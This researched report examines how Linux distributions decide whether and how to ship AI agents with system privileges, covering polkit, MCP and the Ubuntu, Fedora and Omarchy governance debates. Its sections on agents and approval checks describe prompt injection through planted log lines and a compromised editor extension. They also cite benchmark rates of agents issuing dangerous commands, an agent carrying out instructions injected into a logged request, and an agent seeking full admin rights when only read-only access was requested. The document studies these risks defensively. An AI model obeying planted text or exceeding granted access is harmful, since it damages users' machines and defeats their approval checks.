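# Governing AI agents with system privileges in community-maintained operating systems

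## Distributions, system privileges and AI agents

A Linux distribution is a complete operating system that one organisation or community assembles from thousands of independent software projects and keeps up to date. Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and Arch Linux are among the best known. In 2025 and 2026, some distributions and some of the companies behind them began to offer AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on a computer as well as answer questions. On a Linux machine, it might read logs, run commands and change settings. Some agents can do this with system privileges, which let them change the whole machine and not only one user's files.

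In many distributions, volunteers have to decide whether to ship an agent with system privileges, what it may do, who reviews it and who is responsible for the damage when it goes wrong. Their discussions tend to mix these questions with arguments about contributors who use AI to write the distribution's own code and about distributions as platforms for AI developers. For instance, It's FOSS's *Omarchy Bets Its Future on AI Agents* discusses the desktop agents of Omarchy, a young distribution, alongside the limits that projects such as GCC place on AI-written code, though a project could consistently adopt both policies.

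### From upstream to the user's machine

Most Linux users get their software through a distribution. A program's developers, called the upstream project, release its source code. A maintainer, the person responsible for the program's package in the distribution, adapts the code and uploads it to the archive, the official collection from which users install and update software.

*Managing Packages*, a chapter of Debian's developer handbook, describes how packages enter the project's archive. A source package usually keeps the untouched upstream files separate from Debian's changes, so anyone can see what the maintainer altered. The maintainer signs the upload with a cryptographic key, and the archive software accepts it only if that key is in Debian's keyring. Debian's own build machines then normally compile the source in a controlled environment. Archive administrators inspect a package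 by hand when it first arrives, and again if it gains a new installable part. Ordinary updates to "unstable", the branch where development happens, go through automatically.

Fixes to the stable release go through another layer of review. Its release managers want a fix to be minimal, to address a bug of at least "important" severity, and to have reached unstable already. They also ask for the exact difference between the old and new source.

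Users trust the archive, the archive accepts uploads from whoever holds a maintainer's key, and maintainers trust upstream developers, often for more code than one person could read. People review a package most closely when it first enters the archive and before it enters the stable release. Between those points, most updates depend on a single maintainer's judgement.

Some agents reach users without going through a distribution maintainer. As of May 2026, the *AI* chapter of Omarchy's manual describes launchers for several coding agents as small stubs. The first time each stub runs, it downloads the real program from npm, a public registry where JavaScript developers publish their own packages.

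### Who runs a "community-maintained" distribution

Volunteers run Debian, and its rules allow for them sometimes running out of time. The project asks a maintainer who cannot fix a release-blocking bug within two weeks to tag it "help" so that other volunteers can step in. Arch Linux is also run by volunteers but has far fewer packagers.

Fedora is a community project with a corporate sponsor, Red Hat. Engineers on Red Hat's enterprise Linux team started linux-mcp-server, a tool that lets a language model query a Linux system. They presented it to Fedora users in late 2025 in the Fedora Magazine article *Talk to your Fedora system with the Linux MCP Server!*. One reader replied that language models "don't belong in Fedora". A Red Hat engineer who co-wrote the article argued back at length and invited people to contribute tools.

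Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, leads decisions about AI in the distribution. *The future of AI in Ubuntu* (2026) announces that AI features will arrive over the following year as Canonical judges them mature enough. The post first appeared on Ubuntu's public forum and invites discussion there, but Canonical had already set the direction.

Omarchy, which is built on Arch, is led by its founder, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson (DHH). It's FOSS wrote that, in putting agents into the desktop, DHH "made that call for everyone whether they wanted it or not". The project has 512 contributors, according to its website. DHH (2026) explained in *Omacom Foundation launches with $23.7 million* that a new nonprofit will hold the trademarks and fund the infrastructure. The website lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the backers, and users can choose to run their agents on either company's models.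 The term "community-maintained" fits the underlying Arch packages but only loosely describes the layer Omarchy adds on top.

### Root, sudo, polkit and D-Bus

An ordinary Linux account can read and change its owner's files and not much else. The root account can change anything. It can install software, read every log and replace the core of the system. The command sudo lets an authorised user run a single command as root after typing a password. On common settings, further sudo commands then run without a prompt for a few minutes.

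By contrast, desktop programs mostly ask privileged services to act for them, using a message system called D-Bus. When a user clicks a button to format a disk, for example, the disk utility has only the user's ordinary privileges, so it sends a request to a disk service that already has the necessary ones. The service treats the utility as untrusted and checks with polkit, the Linux service that decides whether a program may perform a named privileged action.

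According to the polkit manual, polkit can refuse a request, allow it, or allow it once the user or an administrator has authenticated. In the last case, a password window appears and names the action. If the password is correct, the disk service does the formatting, and the utility that made the request never becomes root.

For some actions, a variant of this answer keeps the approval valid for a short time, about five minutes in the manual's example. During that period, the same program can request the same named action again without a prompt, even if the details differ. For example, if the policy for "manage services" uses this variant, a password typed to let a program restart the network service would also let it stop the firewall two minutes later.

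The password window exists partly to verify that the person at the machine is the user or an administrator. Until recently, that person had usually also thought of the request. With an agent on the machine, the person types the password for a request that the agent composed.

### The agent loop and MCP

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and other agents work in much the same way. The agent program combines the user's question with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the agent program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces an answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

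Everything a tool returns goes into the same running text as the user's question. Labels mark which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and models learn to give some labels more weight, but the model still reads all the parts as one stream of text.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common way to offer tools to a language model. An MCP server is a program that advertises a set of named tools, and the model picks one and fills in its arguments. Before MCP, according to Fedora Magazine, a user with a broken machine copied terminal output into a chat window by hand. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026, so MCP is an obvious choice for a distribution that wants to connect a model to its system.

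MCP standardises the form of a request, but whoever writes the server decides what the request can do. The log tool in Red Hat's server lets the model choose a service, a priority, a start time and a number of lines, and the server builds the command from those values. Another server could offer a tool that runs any command. An agent's own limits do not necessarily apply to its add-ons either. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces, covers only its built-in command tool, and that MCP servers must supply their own guardrails.

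### Three ways an agent comes to hold power

In the simplest arrangement, the agent runs as the logged-in user, as Omarchy's terminal agents do when the user starts them with a command. This access is enough to do considerable harm, because an ordinary account can delete the owner's documents, read saved credentials and edit the files that run at every login. If the user has recently entered a password for sudo, the agent may also be able to run commands as root without entering it again.

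Alternatively, the agent or one of its tools requests root privileges. systemd-mcp is an MCP server for controlling systemd, the program that starts and supervises background services on most distributions. Its November 2025 version, still available on the Go package index (pkg.go.dev's *systemd-mcp*, 2025), checked at startup whether it was running as root. If not, it requested root privileges through pkexec, a polkit tool that runs a program as another user. A process started as root this way has root privileges for as long as it runs, and any narrower limits exist only in its own code.

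The same project then moved to a design in which the server stays an ordinary process and talks to services that are already privileged. In the May 2026 version, documented in pkg.go.dev's *systemd-mcp* (2026), a request to stop or start a service triggers a polkit check for that action, while a request for system logs goes to a small separate service with its own polkit check. The change history in SUSE Package Hub's *Package Release Info* dates the log service to March 2026 and records a fix, five weeks later, to "call authorization before file access". Neither the model nor the MCP server needs to become root, but the protection depends on the code making each check correctly and at the right time.

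### One question about the Wi-Fi

Canonical's post gives a hypothetical example of a user asking for help with a Wi-Fi problem, and Fedora Magazine tested a nearly identical request on a real laptop. It asked a small open-weight model to find out why the Wi-Fi kept cutting out and to fix it. The model called tools to check the network interfaces, the hardware, the status of two network services and the system logs. It found a real and relevant error, in which the wireless card's driver repeatedly failed to queue a buffer for incoming data.

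The proposed repairs were much worse. The model recommended apt, the package tool of Debian and Ubuntu, on a Fedora machine. It suggested driver settings that one reader could not find in the kernel's source code. It also explained error number 28 as a lack of memory, but on Linux it means a lack of space. These were honest mistakes, not the result of an attack, and the answers sounded confident throughout. Red Hat's server had read-only access, so no harm followed. The example's author pointed out that the model had found the fault, and that people also get bad advice on forums. Another reader replied that someone who needs help with a problem probably can't troubleshoot the helper's answer as well. That objection seems right for beginners, who are the people such a tool is meant to serve.

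When an agent has write access, the same sort of error can lead it to take a harmful action. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents for cloud systems, with tools that appeared to run any command. On harmless logs, Llama 3.3 70B issued a dangerous command in 22 of 50 trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 9 of 50, while each of the other six did so in two or fewer. Some of those logs reported closed incidents and listed repairs already made, which a model could mistake for work still to do. Shah classified the commands with pattern-matching rules that the paper calls brittle, so the counts may not be exact.

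Now suppose that one line in the laptop's log contains text that a stranger wrote. Such text is common in logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists web addresses, browser names and DNS queries (lookups of internet names) among the fields that outsiders control, and the names of nearby wireless networks come from whoever set them up. The stranger's line looks like a repair note that attributes the fault to a protective setting and gives a command to turn that setting off. When the agent reads the log at the user's request, the line enters the prompt, and the model may request the command as the next step of the repair.

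Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Through prompt injection, a stranger with no account on a laptop can act through an agent that has the user's privileges and perhaps more. The Record quotes the centre's warning that such attacks "will remain a residual risk".

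In the main part of Shah's test, which planted instructions in the logs, the share of trials in which a model issued the planted command word for word ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86% for Llama 3.3 70B. Noticing the attack did not guarantee safe behaviour. Sonnet flagged the injection in 72% of trials, yet in 19% of trials it issued some other dangerous command of its own. These were handmade attacks on cloud logs, with unusually permissive tools and models that are no longer new, so the percentages will not carry over to a desktop. The difference between models is more informative, because a distribution that lets users pick their own agent, as Omarchy does, has little control over how susceptible their chosen model is. In a demonstration outside benchmark testing, reported by SecurityWeek in August 2026, a firewall blocked a hostile request and logged it word for word. When an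 analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent carried out the instructions in the request.

What a planted instruction can affect depends on how the agent gets its privileges. An agent running as the user exposes the user's files, and one running as root exposes the whole machine. If the agent works through a privileged service, the instruction can trigger only the actions that service offers. Even then, a user who has just asked the agent to fix the network may approve a password prompt for a malicious change to the network settings, because the prompt matches what they asked for.

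The agent itself might also contain a compromised component, even if the log is clean and the model interprets it correctly. Fedora's demonstration combined an agent application called Goose, a model from OpenAI and Red Hat's MCP server, each from a different supplier. Omarchy adds a skill, a folder of instructions that an agent loads to perform a task. Anyone who can alter one of these parts can put a command where the agent looks for legitimate instructions, or insert ordinary malicious code that doesn't depend on the model.

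Shah cites the 2025 compromise of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. An attacker got a prompt into the assistant's extension for a popular code editor, directing the AI to delete cloud storage, shut down servers and remove user accounts. On the laptop, a compromised component like this would arrive as a routine update. It could carry a valid signature if the attacker held the signing key or if a maintainer had packaged the bad version in good faith. Unlike a planted log line, which affects only the machines that record it, a bad update reaches everyone who installs it, whether or not their Wi-Fi works.

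## Deciding whether an agent ships and whether it starts switched on

A distribution can leave an agent out of its archive, package it for users to install if they want it, install it on every machine but leave it off, offer it during setup, or switch it on for everyone. With each successive option, more people end up with a working agent they never asked for, and fewer miss out because they didn't know one existed.

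### From absent to on by default

Leaving an agent out makes the least work for volunteers, who then have nothing to review or update, and keeps the distribution's name off a product that might do damage. It's FOSS's *5 Linux Distros Bringing AI to Your Desktop* repeats a ZDNet list of six distributions that plan to stay free of AI: AerynOS, MX Linux, Debian, Arch Linux, Slackware and Void Linux. A distribution can keep AI out of its desktop and still carry agents in its archive for people who look for them. Debian did vote on AI in 2026, but the vote concerned contributions to the project. Leaving agents out also doesn't keep them off users' machines, since anyone can install one from npm, and Omarchy adds its agents to an Arch base.

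If the archive carries an agent as an optional package, maintainers can build it, sign it and send out fixes, and only users who choose to install it get it. Canonical already distributes language models this way, as snaps, Ubuntu's own package format. Snaps can run in a sandbox and update automatically, and one command installs a version of the model suited to the machine's hardware. These "inference snaps" don't include an agent, but one could ship the same way. However, someone who needs help fixing their Wi-Fi probably won't search the archive for an agent.

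An agent that is installed but off is easier to find, and an administrator can enable it across an office without installing it on each machine. But the code is then on every machine, including those whose owners will never want it. Maintainers have to keep all those copies patched, and a later update could turn the feature on.

Offering the agent at setup means everyone is asked about it once. This is probably the fairest option for beginners, but they have to answer before they know much about what they are accepting, so the wording and any preselected answer matter a lot.

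Switching an agent on by default helps it reach people who click through setup screens without reading them, and it simplifies support because helpers can assume that everyone has the same tool. MakuluLinux takes this approach with Electra, an assistant in a floating bar at the top of the screen. According to It's FOSS, Electra sorts typed requests into chat, code, articles and system commands. It uses models that MakuluLinux's developers run themselves and switches to a local one if the connection drops. A new user therefore starts with an assistant that can run commands and normally depends on a remote service.

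The distribution deepin also has built-in AI, but the risks are lower. Its AI layer, UOS AI, is part of the browser, the mail client and the system search. In version 25.2.1, a user can type "videos larger than 1 GB" and the search tool converts the phrase into filters. A mistake there produces a bad list of files. How cautious a default needs to be depends on what the feature can do, so a tool that runs commands needs a more cautious default than a search box.

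When It's FOSS tried a pre-release version of Omarchy 4, a notification at first boot prompted the user to choose among nine agents, including Claude, Codex, Gemini, Grok and Copilot. None was preselected, and the agent features stayed off if the user skipped the choice. One of those features is a crash watcher, which shows a notification when a program crashes. If the user clicks it, the chosen agent receives the crash details and a skill for diagnosing crashes. The agent asks for confirmation before it reports anything upstream.

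Even when Omarchy's agent is on, it waits for the user to click before it examines a crash. Another distribution could let its agent start work as soon as a program failed. A project should decide explicitly whether to allow this, separately from whether to install the agent, because crash records, like logs, can contain text from strangers.

### Ubuntu's path from dictation towards agents

Jon Seager, Canonical's vice president of engineering, divides AI features into two kinds in *The future of AI in Ubuntu*, the April 2026 roadmap. "Implicit" features use a model to improve something the system already does, such as speech recognition. "Explicit" features are new and obviously AI, such as an agent that troubleshoots the machine. Seager considers dictation a critical accessibility feature rather than an "AI feature", which makes it a natural candidate to ship on every machine.

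After the roadmap appeared, ITPro's *AI is coming to Ubuntu* told readers to expect agentic capabilities in version 26.10. But the AI feature Canonical delivered in that release in October was Myna, a dictation tool. The user presses a keyboard shortcut and speaks, and Myna uses a local speech model to type the words into whatever program is open.

In its release announcement, Canonical (2026) called Myna a "speech-to-text agent". Myna transcribes speech but does not choose or run commands, so it is not an agent in the sense used here. It is opt-in for now, but Canonical plans to include it by default as Ubuntu 28.04, a long-term support release, approaches.

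Canonical also presented Myna as the first step towards an "intent-driven" desktop. In its example, a developer asks for help with failing tests, and Ubuntu analyses the results, finds the relevant code and prepares a workspace. Canonical's *Ubuntu Desktop 26.10 "Stonking Stingray" Roadmap* also aims for a system that understands "context, intent, and user goals". Seager was still making this case in December, when heise online's *Ubuntu-Entwicklungschef im Interview* (2026) summarised his view that the desktop of the future will be intelligent and context-sensitive and won't need the cloud.

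Canonical's next planned addition to Ubuntu is a launcher, a box in which users type to open programs and find files. *Canonical engineer mocks up an Ubuntu launcher that uses AI* (Sneddon, 2026) reported on a prototype in October, and *Ubuntu details plans for a new AI-powered desktop launcher* (Sneddon, 2026) described Canonical's fuller plans a month later. The AI assistance will be optional and run locally, according to Linuxiac's *Ubuntu to Get a New Desktop Launcher with Optional AI Integration* (2026). Goodtech's *Canonical dévoile un lanceur d'IA local pour Ubuntu* (2026) expects a first installable version in January 2027, with strict isolation and no preinstalled models. Its screenshot shows a typed request to change the wallpaper and theme. These are the user's own settings, and changing them normally requires no system privileges.

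By early December 2026, Canonical had released dictation, shown a launcher and described agents that could troubleshoot a whole machine, but it had not announced a release date for an agent with system privileges.

If Canonical continues this approach, users may accept the launcher long before it can do anything risky. Their consent to a tool that opens programs and changes wallpapers doesn't cover restarting services. A distribution that adds such an ability in an update should ask users again, even if the tool's name and icon stay the same.

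### Easier Linux or a refuge from AI

The best argument for shipping an agent is that Linux can do many things that most people can't get it to do. Users often have to make its separately written parts work together. Seager thinks that careful use of language models could "demystify the capabilities of a modern Linux workstation" for a much wider audience, and DHH says that agents will "truly democratize Linux". Someone who is afraid of the terminal now depends on a patient friend or a forum, while an agent would be available at any hour and in most languages. One Ubuntu user, who used AI to translate their message, told Seager that they had resisted AI, gave in, and found some tasks much easier. This is only testimony, and it would take a trial with beginners to learn how often an agent leaves their machines in better shape.

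Another argument for shipping an agent is safety, because many people will run agents whatever their distribution does, and a packaged agent could come with limits that one downloaded in a hurry lacks. Seager makes a similar point about inference snaps, which follow the same confinement rules as other snaps.

Many people chose Linux to get away from built-in AI. One longtime Ubuntu user told Seager that people were leaving Windows for an "AI-free landing space", and that Ubuntu would normally be well placed to provide it. Another, who had used Ubuntu for about 20 years, planned to move to Debian in 2027. Omarchy has lost at least one user over the same issue. IroncladDev, a developer who had left macOS for Omarchy, refused to upgrade to version 4 because he wanted a terminal, a browser and working USB ports, and had no interest in agents.

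Some critics use AI themselves. A reader of GamingOnLinux's *Canonical clarify their AI plans for Ubuntu Linux* (2026) wanted to run models with software of their own choosing and objected to a company adding agentic features alongside them. The reader argued that prompt attacks do their damage through agents and that attackers would target a built-in agent first. This objection bears more directly on a privileged agent than general dislike of AI does, and running the model locally doesn't answer it, because a planted instruction works just as well on a local model.

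It is hard to tell how many users agree with each side. Seager's post had 48 likes. Four of the hostile replies had between 17 and 22 each, while replies that welcomed the plan had three or four. People who reply on a distribution's forum are not a representative sample of its users, and beginners who would benefit from an agent are unlikely to be there.

Offering an agent at setup, and making it as easy to decline as to accept, would give both groups most of what they want on their own machines. It wouldn't satisfy people who object to the project putting its effort and reputation behind AI at all.

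### The dispute over a global off switch

Several Ubuntu users asked Seager for a way to turn off all AI. One wanted a kill switch in both the installer and the settings. Another accepted that a global switch would be hard and proposed a settings page where each AI feature has its own control and is off by default.

Seager said Canonical probably wouldn't add a "global AI killswitch", because that would be "a very complex thing to do 'honestly'" when people get Ubuntu software in so many ways. This is a good reason not to promise a switch that covers everything. Canonical can't reliably disable a model inside another company's editor or an agent the user downloaded from npm. If a switch labelled "no AI" left those running, it would mislead the people who cared most about it.

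However, that reason doesn't apply to a narrower switch. Canonical knows which AI features it ships, so it could put them all under one control and label it accurately. The proposed settings page came close to this.

As the protest grew, Seager posted a clarification, which GamingOnLinux reported on 28 April. All the features would arrive as snaps layered on top of the existing system, so users could remove them. He supposed that this "acts as a sort of kill switch". The features would be strictly opt-in previews in 26.10, and he planned for the setup wizard in later releases to ask users whether they wanted them. Most models are too big to fit in the installer, so users who declined wouldn't have them on their machines. The default configuration would always use local models, and anyone who wanted a cloud service would have to set it up and supply a credential.

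Removing a snap is safer than switching it off. An agent that isn't on the machine can't act on a planted log line, whereas an update or another program might re-enable one that is only switched off. But the user has to know which snaps to remove, and removing them doesn't record a lasting preference, so the next release could still bring a new AI feature in a new snap. A single setting that also applied to future features would be better for a school with 300 laptops, and Canonical could provide one while keeping the snaps removable.

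Some GamingOnLinux readers complained that Canonical should have said all this at the start. One thought the first post had been clear enough, but another replied that it had promised only a bias towards local models and had never mentioned opting in. The reply was closer to the text. Seager had first described agentic features "for those who want it", and the firm commitments on defaults came only after people objected.

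### A company, a founder and a council

After the protest, Canonical made its terms more precise but did not change direction. One user would have preferred that Canonical consult users before deciding, and pointed to the search engine DuckDuckGo, which polled its users about AI and then offered a version without it. Omarchy users who disagree with DHH can skip choosing an agent or stay on an older version. When a company or a founder is in charge, decisions are quick and everyone knows who made them.

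The Fedora Council, the Fedora Project's top governing body, includes elected and appointed community representatives, leaders of current projects and people in roles that Red Hat fills. The *Fedora Council Charter* sets out two ways to decide. One is "lazy approval", also known as lazy consensus, in which the Council assumes consent unless someone raises a valid objection within a stated period, generally three to seven days. CentOS, a related project, describes the method as asking for objections instead of calling for a vote. Fedora's charter reserves it for easily reversed decisions with short-term consequences.

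More significant decisions need full consensus, which means at least three votes in favour and none against. A member who votes -1 stops the process and has to give specific concerns and suggest what would make the proposal acceptable.

### The Fedora AI Developer Desktop vote

In April 2026, Red Hat engineer Gordon Messmer asked the Council to recognise a project called the AI Developer Desktop (*Community Initiative Proposal*, 2026). He wanted to make Fedora a better platform for people who develop AI software, with support for all the major hardware vendors. This is different from giving ordinary users an agent that manages their machines.

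At a meeting on 6 May, the Council approved the project for 12 months by six votes to none. Absent members had until 8 May to object, after which the decision would become final. That gave them two days, less than the charter's usual minimum of three.

The decision never became final. Justin Wheeler, a Council member and the Fedora Community Architect, changed his vote to -1. He called the proposal's plans for the kernel, the core of the operating system, "a massive structural shift" that needed agreement from legal and engineering experts. As conditions for lifting his block, he asked Messmer to incorporate the kernel experts' feedback and state who would maintain the work in the long term.

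Miro Hrončok, an elected representative, then changed his vote too. He had assumed a proposal that only added something to Fedora wouldn't be controversial. "I now see that I was wrong about that," he wrote. The proposal was now blocked, and Wheeler set 22 May as the date when the Council could escalate a deadlock. Under the charter, a majority of members can ask the Fedora Project Leader to settle a dispute that has lasted 14 days.

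By then the discussion had more than 180 replies, according to It's FOSS's *Heavy Community Backlash Blocks Fedora's AI Developer Desktop Initiative*. Much of the anger was about CUDA, NVIDIA's proprietary software for running computations on its graphics cards. Hans de Goede, a Fedora packager, argued that emphasizing CUDA went against the project's commitment to free software and that Fedora should focus on open alternatives from AMD and Intel. Neal Gompa, another contributor, said that Fedora had used its refusal of proprietary software to push vendors towards open solutions, and that the plan would weaken this pressure.

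Others objected to the process. Fabio Valentini sits on the Fedora Engineering Steering Committee (FESCo), which reviews technical changes to the distribution. He learned of the vote only because he happened to come across the Council's meeting.

The dispute was therefore about kernels, proprietary drivers and process, not a privileged assistant. Linuxiac's *Fedora AI Desktop Initiative Blocked After Council Vote Reversal* (2026) likewise concluded that the core disagreement was over how far Fedora should go in building a dedicated AI platform, not whether it should support AI development at all.

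The revised draft, *Fedora AI Developer Desktop Initiative (updated)* (Messmer, 2026), ruled out adding AI tools to Fedora's existing system images, preconfiguring connections to remote AI services, and including any application that monitors how people use the system. Volunteers would build the contested kernels and NVIDIA modules outside Fedora. The draft did include Goose, the agent application from Fedora Magazine's Wi-Fi test, but only in a separate system image that users would have to choose. Few people in the discussion paid attention to Goose's inclusion.

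Wheeler welcomed the revision. Other replies in the thread on *Fedora AI Developer Desktop Initiative (updated)* were split. One contributor said the draft had barely changed and accused its supporters of trying to "openwash" the plan (make it look more open than it was). Another doubted it was the right big idea but saw no reason to stop people from trying it, arguing that a project as broad as Fedora couldn't reject all of AI on principle.

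In July, the Fedora Council closed the proposal and halted the process for approving such initiatives, which it said had failed to give new ideas respectful feedback. Linuxiac's *Fedora Rethinks Community Initiatives After AI Desktop Backlash* pointed out that the AI desktop was now neither official nor banned. Its supporters can continue independently, but to gain official status they would need the Council's approval to use Fedora's trademarks, followed by a technical review by FESCo.

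Lazy consensus treats silence as agreement, so it works only if the people affected know that a question is open. In the original thread, *Fedora AI Developer Desktop Objective*, one participant worried that none of the Council members seemed to have heard from concerned contributors until after the vote. The participant suggested publishing the Council's leanings before it votes, so that people could react in time. A community deciding on an agent could do the same with little extra work for volunteers.

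The other is the charter's test of whether a decision is easy to reverse. An optional package passes because maintainers can withdraw it and few people will notice. An agent that is on by default fails because people will have come to rely on it, and its changes to their machines will remain after it is gone. Under Fedora's rules, enabling an agent by default would therefore need full consensus.

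## Setting what the agent may do without asking

Once an agent is on a user's machine, the distribution has to decide which actions the agent can take without the user's approval. One example is linux-mcp-server, the Red Hat tool that Fedora Magazine connected to a laptop with bad Wi-Fi. Its developers started with read-only tools, then added a way for a model to write scripts and run them after some checks. Red Hat also offers it to users of Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), its commercial system. As of August 2026, Red Hat still called it a developer preview, its label for unfinished software that it doesn't support.

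### What read-only tools can reveal

linux-mcp-server gives a model only read-only tools by default. Stacklok, a registry of MCP servers, lists 19 of these tools, covering system information, services, processes, logs, the network and storage. Red Hat vets the commands the tools run in advance, and the model can't open a general command line.

The tools can read whatever the account running them can read. On a local machine, they normally run under the account of the user who started the agent. To inspect another machine, the MCP server logs in over SSH. Red Hat's *Using the MCP server for RHEL to enable AI assistants* tells administrators to create a separate, non-root account for these logins.

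Without root, some tools return incomplete results. The network tool, for instance, may miss some connections. RHEL Lightspeed, the Red Hat team that develops the server, recommends an account with the minimum privileges required. But its *Security Best Practices* also explains how to add that account to the groups that can read system logs, because a troubleshooting agent isn't much use without the logs.

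Read-only tools can't break the machine, but they can expose secrets. The tool for reading log files opens only files the administrator has listed, and the list starts empty. This restriction seems to work. In another of Fedora Magazine's tests, about disk space, policy had blocked the model's access to the system log, according to the model's output.

The general file-reading tool is much less restricted. According to the source code in RHEL Lightspeed's *Storage Tools*, it takes the full path of a file and returns the contents. RHEL Lightspeed's *Configuration Reference* documents a size limit of 1,048,576 bytes for the tool but no list of allowed files. The size limit would not protect a private SSH key, which is a few thousand bytes at most. If the server runs as the logged-in user, a model could request that user's SSH keys, saved access tokens or private documents.

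A hosted model's provider also receives whatever the tools return. Máirín Duffy, who co-wrote the Fedora Magazine article, told a reader that the sensitive data on a personal system was a reason to use a local model. Duffy also said that larger hosted models were faster and gave better results. A distribution that defaults to a local model for privacy will therefore give many users a weaker assistant.

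A local model doesn't remove the risk entirely, because the agent may have other tools that can send data out. An attacker could plant an instruction to read a key with linux-mcp-server and post it to a website with a browser tool. A sensible default would limit file reading to system configuration, which is what the model needed to diagnose a broken web server in Red Hat's demonstration. Reading a file in the user's home folder would then require approval.

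Read-only tools also can't stop users from following bad advice. After the model recommended apt commands on Fedora, one reader pointed out that even a useless command can do harm if it starts with sudo, because later sudo commands may then run without a password. In response, Duffy added a warning to the article to review the model's output before using it.

### How guarded command execution works

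Fixed tools can only answer questions their developers anticipated. When Duffy asked whether the laptop was ready for the next version of Fedora, the model had no tool for checking packages, so it gave Duffy a list of commands to run and waited for the output.

RHEL Lightspeed's *Guarded Command Execution* describes an experimental feature that lets the model write its own scripts. A setting controls which tools the model gets. The default, "fixed", provides only the read-only tools, while "run_script" provides only the script tools and "both" provides everything. RHEL Lightspeed warns that "both" may not work better than "run_script", because scripts can do everything the fixed tools can and the extra choices may confuse the model.

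The model first submits a script, a plain-language description of it and a label for whether it is read-only. The server sends these to a gatekeeper, a second language model that reviews the script before it runs. The gatekeeper checks that the description is accurate, that a script labelled read-only really is, and that the script follows the server's policy. It also looks for malicious code, security holes and code that is needlessly hard to follow.

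RHEL Lightspeed's *Script Execution* lists seven possible verdicts, including "OK", "POLICY", "UNCLEAR", "DANGEROUS" and "MALICIOUS". The gatekeeper explains any problem it finds so the model can correct the script and try again. When a script passes, the server issues a token that the model must present to run it. If the script changes the system, its details must also match the ones the gatekeeper checked, which should prevent the model from getting approval for one script and running another.

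A script that is classified as read-only runs immediately. If the script changes the system, the user first sees the description, can open the exact command, and decides whether to allow it. If the user allows it, the script runs in a sandbox where possible. As of May 2026, RHEL Lightspeed called this sandboxing "rudimentary".

The gatekeeper's policy has two hard-coded rules. Scripts may install software only from repositories (package collections) already configured on the machine, and may not add new ones. They may not download anything else from the internet. RHEL Lightspeed plans to let administrators write their own policies.

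Both rules depend on a language model detecting a violation. A sandbox that blocked network access would stop a forbidden download even if the gatekeeper failed to detect it. The repository rule also allows more than its wording suggests. It would let a model install software from any repository already on the laptop in Fedora Magazine's upgrade test, including those from Google and Microsoft and several from Copr, a Fedora service where people publish packages outside the official archive.

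### The inode repair

In a demonstration by Brian Smith, a Red Hat product manager, users couldn't create files in a folder called /app1. They got a disk-full error, although the disk had plenty of free space. Smith asked the model to find the cause.

A fixed tool confirmed that 9.7 GB was free. The model then wrote a script to check the inodes, the records Linux keeps for each file and folder. All 12,583,104 were in use. Another script found that about 12.5 million belonged to one folder, /app1/source.

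Smith didn't know whether those files were safe to delete, and the person responsible for the application was away. As a temporary fix, Smith asked the model to let inodes use 5% more of the disk. The model looked up the command in the manual, found that the current limit was 30%, and prepared a script to raise it to 35%. It labelled this script as a change, so an approval window appeared. Smith clicked "Allow", the script ran, and the model checked that inodes were available again.

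Assuming the usual 512 bytes per inode on this type of file system, 12.58 million inodes take up about 6 GiB, or 30% of a 20 GiB disk. Raising the limit to 35% makes room for about 2.1 million more files. That would get the application working again but wouldn't stop it from creating millions of small files.

The model ran about six scripts, and Smith had to approve only one. The feature should work this way, investigating quickly and interrupting the user only for the decision that matters. But Smith had chosen the repair, named the command and known not to delete the files. A beginner would probably have asked the model to "fix it" and then had to judge whatever it proposed.

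In a training exercise from Red Hat, the user asks the model to fix a web server that won't start. The model finds that someone has typed "LListen" instead of "Listen" in a configuration file. It requests approval to run a script that corrects the typo, then requests approval for a second script that corrects the typo and restarts the server. Red Hat tells participants to allow each script once, so that approval for one doesn't carry over to the next.

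### What the checks can miss

The server comes without a model, so the quality of the gatekeeper depends on the one the user chooses. RHEL Lightspeed names three models it has tested: Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss:120b and gpt-oss:20b. As of May 2026, the score for each was "??". The smallest, gpt-oss:20b, is the model that recommended apt on a Fedora laptop. It might still be a decent gatekeeper, since checking a script is a different task from diagnosing a fault, but a distribution shouldn't assume so. Maintainers should run the evaluation suite in the server's source code on any gatekeeper they plan to recommend.

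Mistakes about the read-only label are particularly serious. If the model labels a harmful script as read-only and the gatekeeper agrees, the user never sees the script, and only the sandbox can limit the damage.

The gatekeeper's listed checks also compare the script with the model's description, not with what the user asked for. If a planted log line led the model to turn off the firewall, the model could accurately describe the script as "Turn off the firewall to restore the connection". The gatekeeper might still reject the script as dangerous, but comparing it with the description wouldn't reveal that the user never asked for this. The automated check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also takes the user's request into account. In one case inside Anthropic, it caught the agent trying to grant full administrative control when someone had asked for read-only access to billing.

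Sometimes the description contains an error that is hard to spot. In Fedora Magazine's disk-space test, the model recommended the command "podman system prune -a" to clear out unused containers, which are isolated environments for running software. According to its description, the command would delete only items that no running or stopped container was using, but it also deletes stopped containers and any data stored inside them. A gatekeeper or user would need to know the command well to catch the error.

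Some commands reveal almost nothing about their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents harming users' files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in setup.py. Uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of the reports, and automatic approval contributed to 80. The study looked only at cases where something had gone wrong, so these counts show how approvals fail but can't show how often they do.

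A setting can also remove the approval step. Some agent programs can display the server's own approval window. With others, the server relies on the program's ordinary permission prompt, which stops appearing for script changes once a user selects "Always Allow". RHEL Lightspeed warns against selecting that option. In Red Hat's training exercise, the agent program starts in a mode that approves everything, and participants have to switch it to a stricter one. A distribution that packages both the agent program and the server should configure them to require approval, so that users don't have to.

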